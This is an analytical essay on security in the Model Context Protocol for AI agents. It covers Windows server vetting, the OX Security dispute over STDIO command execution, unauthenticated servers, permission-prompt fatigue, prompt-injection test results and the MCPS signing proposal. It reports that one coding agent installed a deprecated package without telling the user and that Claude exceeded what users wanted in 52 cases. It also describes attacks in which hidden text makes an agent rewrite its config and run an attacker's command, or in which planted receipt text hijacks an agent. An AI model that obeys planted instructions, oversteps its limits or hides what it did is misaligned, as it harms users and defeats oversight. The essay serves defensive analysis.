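Suppose a small company earns $20,000 a year from customers who book appointments through agents, and making its server meet a stricter standard would cost $5,000 a year. If a client used by 30 percent of those customers refuses the old server, the company loses $6,000 a year and should comply. But if half of the affected customers switch to another client, it loses only $3,000 and has no financial reason to comply. With that much switching, the client would need more than 50 percent of the customers before compliance paid.

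A client that refused popular servers could lose customers to a competitor. Google took a smaller risk with Chrome's HTTP warning because most users would not see it in a typical week. A client that started refusing popular servers now might annoy its users every day.

A client could reduce this risk by warning people before it refused anything, or by refusing only servers that request dangerous permissions, such as running commands. Several client makers could also act together. But an agreement among competitors to shut out some servers could interest competition regulators, especially if those companies also offered their own servers.

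### A gate on Windows

Microsoft has designed something closer to the gate that browser makers control. In Microsoft's *Securing the Model Context Protocol* (2025), it announced five conditions that a server would have to meet before Windows would list it for agents to find:

- The developer must sign the code, so that Windows can check who published it and withdraw trust later.
- The server cannot change its description of a tool while it is running. Otherwise, a server could win approval for a harmless tool and then slip instructions for the model into its description.
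- The interfaces that the server exposes must go through security testing.
- The server must have a package identity, a unique identity that Windows can recognise.
- The server must declare the privileges it needs.

Windows would also route all traffic between clients and servers through its own software, where it could record actions and ask for consent. People would have to approve each pairing of a client and a tool. Someone with three agents and 20 tools could face 60 approvals, so Microsoft may again prompt users too often, as it did with Vista.

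Microsoft said the five conditions might change during testing, and that it would enforce its protections by default at general release. The public preview came in late 2025, according to Thurrott's *Ignite 2025*. In March 2026 the feature was still available only through the Dev and Beta channels, where volunteers test unfinished versions of Windows. Origin's *ODR* (2026) examined how the feature worked. In May 2026 Microsoft still labelled it a prerelease product.

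In the preview, servers on the list run under a separate user account and can reach only approved resources. According to Microsoft, a server without a package identity does not appear unless the user turns on a setting called "Reduce protections for agent connectors". That name should discourage some people from using it. By default, Windows also leaves out servers packaged in the MCP bundle format.

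The Windows list does restrict servers, but a client can bypass it by starting a server itself. The agents that Microsoft named as already working with the list were its own. A server's developer loses little by failing Microsoft's conditions while customers can reach the server through other clients. The photo editor in the earlier example could not avoid UAC, which applied to every program on Vista.

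Microsoft's plan to run only signed programs by default might close part of the gap. But many local MCP servers are scripts that run inside a general-purpose program such as Node.js. Windows might check only that Node.js has a valid signature and let the script run.

### The dispute over local servers

MCP's most public security dispute is also about starting a server. A client can reach a server over the internet or start one on the user's own computer. In the second method, called STDIO, the client runs a command from its configuration, then exchanges messages with the new program through standard input and output, the ordinary text channels between programs.

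The command might download and run a calendar server, but it might equally run something else, because the client passes on whatever the configuration contains. One example quoted by the security company Cantina installs a malicious package and then sends the user's private login key to a stranger's website.

In spring 2026 OX Security, which sells tools for finding such problems, published several ways for attackers to choose the command. Some web-based AI products let outsiders enter one through a settings page and ran it on their own servers. Windsurf, a programming tool, was vulnerable to prompt injection. Hidden text could make its agent edit the configuration file and run the attacker's command without a click from the user, according to *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)* from bdtechtalks.

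OX asked Anthropic to change the official libraries, since every product that used them would then inherit the protection. It suggested that the libraries run only commands declared in advance in a manifest, or only those on an approved list. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, which sided with OX, mentions two more proposals, that developers who build commands from changing input should have to switch on a "dangerous mode", and that directories should require manifests signed by developers whose identity they had verified.

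According to OX, Anthropic declined, calling the behaviour "expected". It said that STDIO was secure by default and that developers were responsible for checking input before it reached a command. Microsoft and LangChain, which makes a popular toolkit for building agents, gave OX much the same answer. The Model Context Protocol's security documentation also lists attacks between a local client and server among intentional behaviours that are not vulnerabilities. Notes from a maintainers' meeting on 31 March describe STDIO as "arbitrary local binary execution".

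Anthropic had a point, because a feature for starting programs cannot be safe against someone who gets to choose the program. OX's own findings also cast doubt on one of its remedies, a list of approved commands. Upsonic, a product that already had such a list, could still be attacked by giving harmful arguments to npx, a standard tool for running packages. Leaving npx off the list would have stopped this but also blocked many legitimate servers.

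Leaving the matter to each developer has not worked well either. OX listed ten vulnerable products, and by its count only three had released a patch. Anderson's argument for fixing a whole class of bugs at once applies here, and the "dangerous mode" looks like the easiest way to do it. Developers who needed commands that can change could restore them with one line of code, and careless developers would learn that there was a risk to consider. The mode would probably not have helped Windsurf's users, because the attacker changed the configuration itself.

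OX counted 150 million downloads, which is not the number of victims, and "up to" 200,000 vulnerable servers, which is an upper limit.

MCP's maintainers had tried to address the danger with a rule that requires any client offering one-click installation of local servers to show the exact command, mark it as potentially dangerous and get the user's approval. The rule covers installation by a person more clearly than an edit by the agent. The maintainers also have nothing like a root store from which they could remove a client that breaks the rule.

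The dispute counts somewhat against the claim about norms. Anthropic created the protocol and its libraries, so it could have changed other companies' products without dominating any market, but it thought the change was wrong. Anderson would probably have predicted this of a young platform. But Microsoft and LangChain took the same view, so the refusal may just reflect a common opinion among engineers about who should check a command.

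### Is it better to move early?

The best reason to set strict defaults now is that they would still break little. If a new requirement took five hours of work on each of the 10,000 servers that the MCP project counted, developers would spend 50,000 hours on it, or about 25 person-years. Microsoft's halt in 2002 took about 1,400 person-years. Even with OX's upper figure of 200,000 servers, the total would be 500 person-years, and many of those servers probably run the same software, so one fix would cover several.

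Early habits also tend to last. Stanley's *MCP security isn't inevitable* compares MCP with Universal Plug and Play, the feature that had a critical flaw in Windows XP. The designers of Universal Plug and Play assumed that home networks were safe, and manufacturers copied the convenient version into millions of devices. Cautious administrators eventually turned it off, but almost everyone else left it on.

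Stanley saw the same thing beginning with MCP. Researchers at BlueRock had analysed more than 7,000 servers and suggested that 36.7 percent might let an attacker make the server fetch pages from a company's internal network, though Stanley acknowledged that the exact figure was open to dispute. Researchers at Cyata had also shown that when an agent used two of Anthropic's official servers together, one for files and one for the programming tool Git, text planted in a project could make it run an attacker's code. Developers copy official examples, which is why Microsoft's engineers gave their sample code top priority in 2002.

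Stanley's more hopeful comparison was with OAuth, the standard that lets people log in to one site with an account from another. Early versions of OAuth were easy to use unsafely. Its community documented the known attacks, withdrew the risky methods and built tests that showed whether a product followed the safe ones, so buyers could tell a secure implementation from a poor one. This happened without a dominant vendor forcing the changes, but it took years, and MCP's users are exposed in the meantime.

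MCP's defaults may become harder to change. Since July 2026, its rules have required at least twelve months' notice before a feature is removed. Large companies want that stability before they build on a protocol. But if the maintainers had decided in December 2026 to remove the current form of STDIO, they would have had to keep it until at least December 2027. By comparison, Google gave certificate authorities 102 days to stop using P-256 keys.

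A client that moves early also risks losing customers, because no client is yet so popular that developers must follow its rules. A shared standard reduces this risk by letting competitors adopt a rule together. OpenAI and Anthropic have already cooperated on MCP Apps, an extension that lets servers show interactive screens inside a client, and the Agentic AI Foundation credited its own neutral governance for making that possible. But MCP Apps gave developers something new, and agreeing to take something away from them will be harder. Certificate authorities twice voted against shorter certificate lifetimes before Apple imposed them.

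### Buyers, governments and insurers

Large customers could apply some of the pressure that no single client can. Suppose a bank with 20,000 employees lets them use only servers that declare their privileges. A software company that wants the bank's business will change its server, whichever clients the bank uses, and its other customers will probably get the safer version too.

Companies can already control which agent tools their staff use. The July 2026 version of MCP lets a company use its login system to control which servers its staff can reach, and Windows administrators can set permissions for each agent. Microsoft keeps an inventory of MCP servers and governs their use inside the company. But companies have to care enough to use these controls. The Air Force's complaints helped push Microsoft to act in 2002, but few customers were willing to leave. Strict buyers could also protect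 themselves without making the rest of the market safer. Stanley feared a world of well-run islands surrounded by everyone else's unsafe servers, including those that students install at home from the first directory they find.

Governments can set conditions on what they buy and make rules for others. The White House order of 2015 got many more federal websites to use HTTPS, and a similar order could set conditions for agents in federal agencies. Binding private companies would take a law. Legislators would have to define a safe agent in terms that still made sense as the technology changed, and officials would have to check compliance. The White House had an easier job in 2015 because anyone could test from outside whether a website used HTTPS.

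Insurers might charge more to companies whose agents can run commands without approval, or refuse to cover them. To set a price, an insurer needs to know how much safer one product is than another. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that there was no rigorous, standard way to compare how well agents resist prompt injection, and that nobody independently verified AI companies' own tests. An insurer is therefore in much the same position as the buyers in Akerlof's used-car market. Anthropic wants the US standards agency NIST to maintain shared tests with industry groups, and those tests would help insurers as much as customers.

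## Is there anything like HTTPS that an agent vendor could require?

Google could demand HTTPS because the protocol was already complete and Chrome could check in a single connection whether a site had a valid certificate. Microsoft had no such test for its cookie codes, so websites sent whatever codes Internet Explorer would accept.

An MCP client could test for several protections almost as easily as a browser checks for HTTPS. Others depend on how a model or a person will react to something they have not seen yet, which no quick test can determine.

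| Protection | What a client can check | What it still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Login on a remote server | Whether the server turns away a request without credentials | Whether the login is well built, or needed at all |
| Signed package | Whether the publisher's signature matches the files | What the program does |
| Fixed tool descriptions | Whether a description has changed since the user approved it | Whether the change is harmful |
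| Declared permissions | Whether the server lists what it needs | Whether it needs all of it |
| Sandboxing (confining a program to chosen files and addresses) | Its own sandbox around a local server | What the server does with the files it can reach |
| Resistance to prompt injection | How a model handles known attacks | How it will handle new ones |
| Informed approval | That someone clicked | Whether they understood |
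| Honest purpose | Nothing directly | Whether the developer means harm |

### Servers without a login

The first version of MCP, in November 2024, did not require remote servers to have a login. Later versions set out how a login should work, using OAuth, but left it optional (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

The most careful count is in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2026). The researchers searched two databases of internet-connected machines for signs of MCP and sent each of 28,715 candidates the message a client uses to open a connection. Of the 7,973 that answered as MCP servers, 40.55 percent let anyone use their tools, 29 percent relied on a fixed key or token, and 30 percent used OAuth. Most of the open servers they sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one exposed a company's internal customer database, with more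 than 5,000 records of names, phone numbers and addresses.

Other scans are hard to compare with this one. In July 2026, *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reported that 91.8 percent of the 414 servers tested lacked OAuth, but some of those may have used keys instead. In December, *MCP Server Security Best Practices & OAuth Guide (2026 Data)* (Aleinikov, 2026) reported that 53 percent of 8,774 remote servers had no login. Those figures came from a directory of servers, so the rise from 40 percent may reflect a different mix of servers rather than worse security.

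A client could detect a missing login in one connection, much as Chrome detects a missing certificate. But every website benefits from HTTPS, whereas a server that only gives out bus times doesn't need a login. A client could instead require a login only when a server's list of tools looks dangerous. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* counted 12,520 reachable services on 28 April 2026, and 687 of them advertised tools for controlling a computer, such as running commands. Censys judged the tools by their names and did not try them, so some were probably harmless. A developer could also avoid a rule like this by giving a tool a blander name.

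A login does not make a server secure either. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 OAuth servers end to end and found at least one flaw in every one. In the most common flaw, found in 96.6 percent of them, the login service accepted new client programs without enough checks, which could let an attacker obtain access meant for someone else. The researchers were able to test 119 of the 2,428 servers with OAuth, so their sample may not be typical. Their software raised 379 alerts, of which 325 were real. A client maker could run similar tests, but some involve sending deliberately faulty requests to another company's login service.

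Keys have a different weakness, which is that people leave them in public files. *Hardcoded MCP credentials found in public GitHub files* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the security company Hush examined about 82,000 configuration files on the code-sharing site GitHub. In 12 percent of the places where a key or password belongs, Hush found one written directly into the file. Of the credentials whose expiry Hush could determine, 80 percent did not expire by default. Let's Encrypt limited its certificates to 90 days partly because keys leak.

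### Signed packages and changing descriptions

Signing a package proves who published it and that nobody has altered it since. But *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) points out that the signature covers everything inside, including any hidden routine or compromised component. Signing would still help users avoid impostors, and Microsoft planned to require it for servers on the Windows list. Kraishan's *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) describes signing as largely absent from MCP's public registry.

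Old packages cause trouble even when they are genuine. *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a Glow Labs study of sessions in which AI coding agents installed or suggested abandoned MCP servers. In 98 percent of these sessions, the agent apparently remembered the server's name from its training data. One agent looked up a package, read that it was deprecated, installed it anyway and did not tell the user. A client could do better by checking the package itself instead of leaving the decision to the model. Nadav Claude Cohen, one of the researchers, warned that this "works only if every harness does it", a harness being the software that runs the agent.

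Tool descriptions matter more for agents than for ordinary software, because the model reads them as guidance. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, notes that clients have no built-in way to tell whether a tool has changed since the user approved it. Kraishan examined all 21,643 servers in the public registry in August 2026. Among the 8,900 with more than one version, 51.1 percent had changed their advertised description, packages or address, and 40.6 percent did so without changing any identifier. In 370 cases the server's remote address moved to a different host while its name stayed the same.

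Many of these changes were probably innocent, such as a clearer description or a move to a cheaper hosting company. The registry does not record the descriptions of individual tools, so how often they change is unknown. But the client receives those descriptions directly, so it could store a fingerprint of each one when the user approves it, check it at every connection, and ask for approval again if the description has changed. The server's developer would not have to do anything.

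The question might also come up rarely enough that people would read it. Over the year or so that Kraishan's version records cover, someone who used ten of the multi-version servers would have seen changes in about five of them on average, though some may have changed more than once. Even if tool descriptions changed ten times as often, that would be about one question a week, far fewer than the dozens of prompts a day that a programming agent can produce.

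### What software can tell about other software

A client might try to scan each server's code for flaws and refuse any server that fails. Kraishan checked his own scanner's findings by hand. Its reports that a server accepted any version of some component were right 93 percent of the time, because that flaw is visible in a single line of code. Its reports of excessive permissions were right 24 percent of the time, and its reports of flaws that let an attacker insert commands, 17 percent. To recognise this last kind of flaw, a scanner has to work out how the program will later use a piece of text.

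Scanners therefore disagree widely. *Rethinking MCP Security* (2026), a study of servers in operation, found that existing scanners flagged 96.89 percent of them as risky and that these warnings were unreliable. The scanner used in Schipper's *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts* (2026) puts 63 percent of servers in its lowest risk band. A client that accepted only servers in the lowest risk band would block about a third of the market with Schipper's scanner and nearly all of it with the others.

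Declared permissions are more promising, because a client that can enforce a declaration doesn't have to trust it. If the expense server from the earlier example declares that it reads one folder and contacts one company's website, the client can run it in a sandbox that allows only those two things. A developer who asks for too little will hear about it when the server fails. If the developer asks for everything, the client can at least show that the list is unusually long.

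Sandboxing works only for servers on the user's own computer, because a client cannot see inside a remote one. A sandbox also can't stop a server from misusing access it legitimately has, so the expense server could still send the whole folder to the permitted website. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the company's own sandbox as safe but "high-maintenance", because each new ability needs configuring and anything that needs wider network access breaks the isolation.

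### The permission prompt

Chrome shows its HTTP warning because a check has failed, whereas an agent client usually shows a permission prompt because it has no check to run and needs the user to judge. The prompt is therefore a weak counterpart of the browser warning, and vendors now have figures on how weak it is.

Users approved 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic had earlier reported 93 percent, and home administrators approved about 90 percent of UAC's prompts. A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 professional testers to do programming tasks and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about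 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

People paid more attention when Claude showed them a whole plan, and rejected 39 percent of plans. But many had stopped looking at individual prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skipped them. Other products never asked for permission. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) found that 62.8 percent of the MCP applications it examined run a tool without approval.

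One approval can also cover more than the user expected. In a test by OX Security, a user gave a malicious server permanent permission to read a harmless file, and the server then read a sensitive one without another prompt, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn*. OX used an old model, Haiku 3.5, and a newer model might have noticed. Anthropic replied that permanent permission is designed to work that way.

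In August 2026 Anthropic replaced most of Claude Code's prompts by default with "auto mode", which passes risky-looking actions to a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow them. The user hears about it only if the agent gets stuck or needs a decision. The classifier blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands in the experiment. In October the company announced that it would make auto mode the default in most Claude apps.

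These are a vendor's figures for its own product. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been more careless than people working on real projects. On a harder test, with 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, the classifier missed 17 percent, or about nine. Anthropic said the classifier should not replace careful human review of important systems. Still, the gap between 13.6 and 89 percent is large enough that the classifier would probably do better than most people even if both figures were somewhat wrong.

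Using a classifier to approve actions silently makes Microsoft's approach harder to copy. UAC's prompts put pressure on developers, who could reduce them by improving their programs. The developer of an MCP server could do little to avoid permission prompts, and without prompts, customers have even less chance to notice a careless server. A client could restore some pressure by asking users only about servers that fail a check, such as one with no login or a changed description.

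### How well agents resist planted instructions

Anthropic published unusually good prompt-injection results with the same announcement. It hired Trajectory Labs to test programming agents in 72 scenarios where the material an agent read contained an attacker's instructions. Trajectory Labs ran each scenario ten times, using the versions available on 17 July 2026.

| Model and product | Mode | Attacks that succeeded |
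|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | Auto mode | 0% |
| The latest Claude models in Claude Code | No permission checks | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex | Automatic review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex | Full access | 19.03% |

Anthropic commissioned and published the test. OpenAI released a new version of its automatic review shortly before publication, which might have changed OpenAI's result. Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks against an older Claude model, and attacks tuned against the current Claude models or GPT-5.6 Sol might succeed more often.

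None of the 720 attempts against each Claude model in auto mode succeeded, but the true success rate for attacks of this kind could still be as high as about 0.4 percent if the attempts were independent. They were not fully independent, because each of the 72 scenarios appeared ten times. Counting only the scenarios, the limit is about 4 percent. The difference matters to someone whose agent reads hundreds of strangers' emails a week.

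A client maker could require a minimum score on a test like this. But a passing score would not show that a model can resist attacks invented later, and a company could train its model on the test. Certificates do not have this problem, because seeing a million valid signatures does not help an attacker forge another.

### Would "MCPS" be the HTTPS of agents?

Raza Sharif of CyberSecAI has proposed a security layer called MCPS. In *We submitted MCPS to the IETF*, posted under the username razashariff, he wrote, "MCP is HTTP. We're building HTTPS." He first submitted it in March 2026 to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardised TLS and ACME. It is a working draft, not an adopted standard.

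In *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026, August version), each client and server gets a "passport", a signed file that ties a key to the holder's identity and web address. A trust authority, which works like a certificate authority (CA), issues the passport. Client and server then sign every message and add a timestamp and a random number that they use only once. Developers can sign tool descriptions, and clients keep fingerprints of them.

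If the expense server used MCPS, altering a claim on its way there would invalidate the signature. The server would reject a payment request that someone had recorded and sent again, because its random number would already have been used. An impostor could not present a passport for the real server's address, and a client would notice if the tool's description changed.

But the receipt with a hidden instruction would pass every check. The real server would sign it and deliver it unchanged, and the model would read the attacker's text. A dishonest developer could likewise sign a harmful tool. Sharif acknowledges this and warns software makers not to treat a valid signature as evidence that a tool is safe. The name "MCP Secure" might still mislead users, as Chrome's "Secure" label did on phishing sites.

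The comparison with HTTPS is also inexact because remote MCP servers can already use HTTPS. MCPS would add protection where an intermediary, such as a company's security gateway, decrypts the traffic and passes it on. That gap is real but much smaller than the one plain HTTP left for someone reading a web page in a café.

The draft also allows only one signature algorithm, P-256, so changing the algorithm would take a new version of the protocol. By default, a client that sets no minimum trust level can connect to a server that does not support MCPS, so users would gain little until a major client set a minimum.

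### What would have to be free

Let's Encrypt made certificates free and removed most of the work involved. An equivalent for agents would have to do the same for whatever clients required. Signing identities would be the easiest part, because software can check that a developer controls a web address, as ACME does. Sharif's third trust level requires such a check.

His fourth level also requires a security audit, which software cannot yet do reliably. The registry that Kraishan studied held 72,606 server versions, published over about a year. Auditing each for one day would take about 330 people working full time for a year, whereas Let's Encrypt runs with a dozen engineers.

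Requiring logins would bring the largest immediate benefit. A free service would have to provide the login, connect it to the server and keep it correctly configured, since developers who build their own evidently make mistakes. Hosting companies could then switch it on for their customers, as they did with certificates. Padilla lists several popular hosts, including Vercel and Render, that let customers publish an MCP server without a login. Censys found that eight networks hosted about half of the services it counted, although some of the companies running them rent out bare machines and don't control what runs on them.

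Another reason the service would need to be fully automatic is that people are unlikely to fill in a form for a server they plan to keep for only a few days. Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed in one July run, 41.6 percent had disappeared three days later.

MCPS does not yet offer anything like this. Its code is open, but CyberSecAI's *MCPS* page describes the protocol as "Patent pending", which a company would want explained before building on it. *MCP Is Dead. Long Live MCPS* also advertises Sharif's hosted service, which adds signatures without any change to the server. All traffic would pass through his proxy, which could read it. The signatures would protect a message only after it reached the proxy, so a change made between the server and the proxy would go unnoticed.

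### Partial fixes

Optimists can reply that Windows became safer without any one fix like HTTPS. The firewall, DEP and ASLR helped without repairing any faulty code. On this view, a client should require logins, fingerprints and sandboxes now rather than wait for a cure for prompt injection. Anthropic makes a similar argument for its classifier, which it says "doesn't need to be flawless to be valuable".

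The evidence favours this for ordinary break-ins. A login would have protected the exposed customer database, whatever any model did. The comparison is less encouraging for prompt injection, because ASLR usually gave an attacker only one guess, whereas an attacker whose planted text fails can often send another email. At a success rate of 5.83 percent, and assuming the attempts are independent, 12 attempts would give the attacker better than even odds of succeeding at least once.

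Sandboxes and narrow permissions hold up better against repeated attempts because they limit what a successful attack can reach. If the expense agent can read receipts and submit claims but cannot open the mailbox, an attacker cannot make it forward emails, however many poisoned receipts they send.
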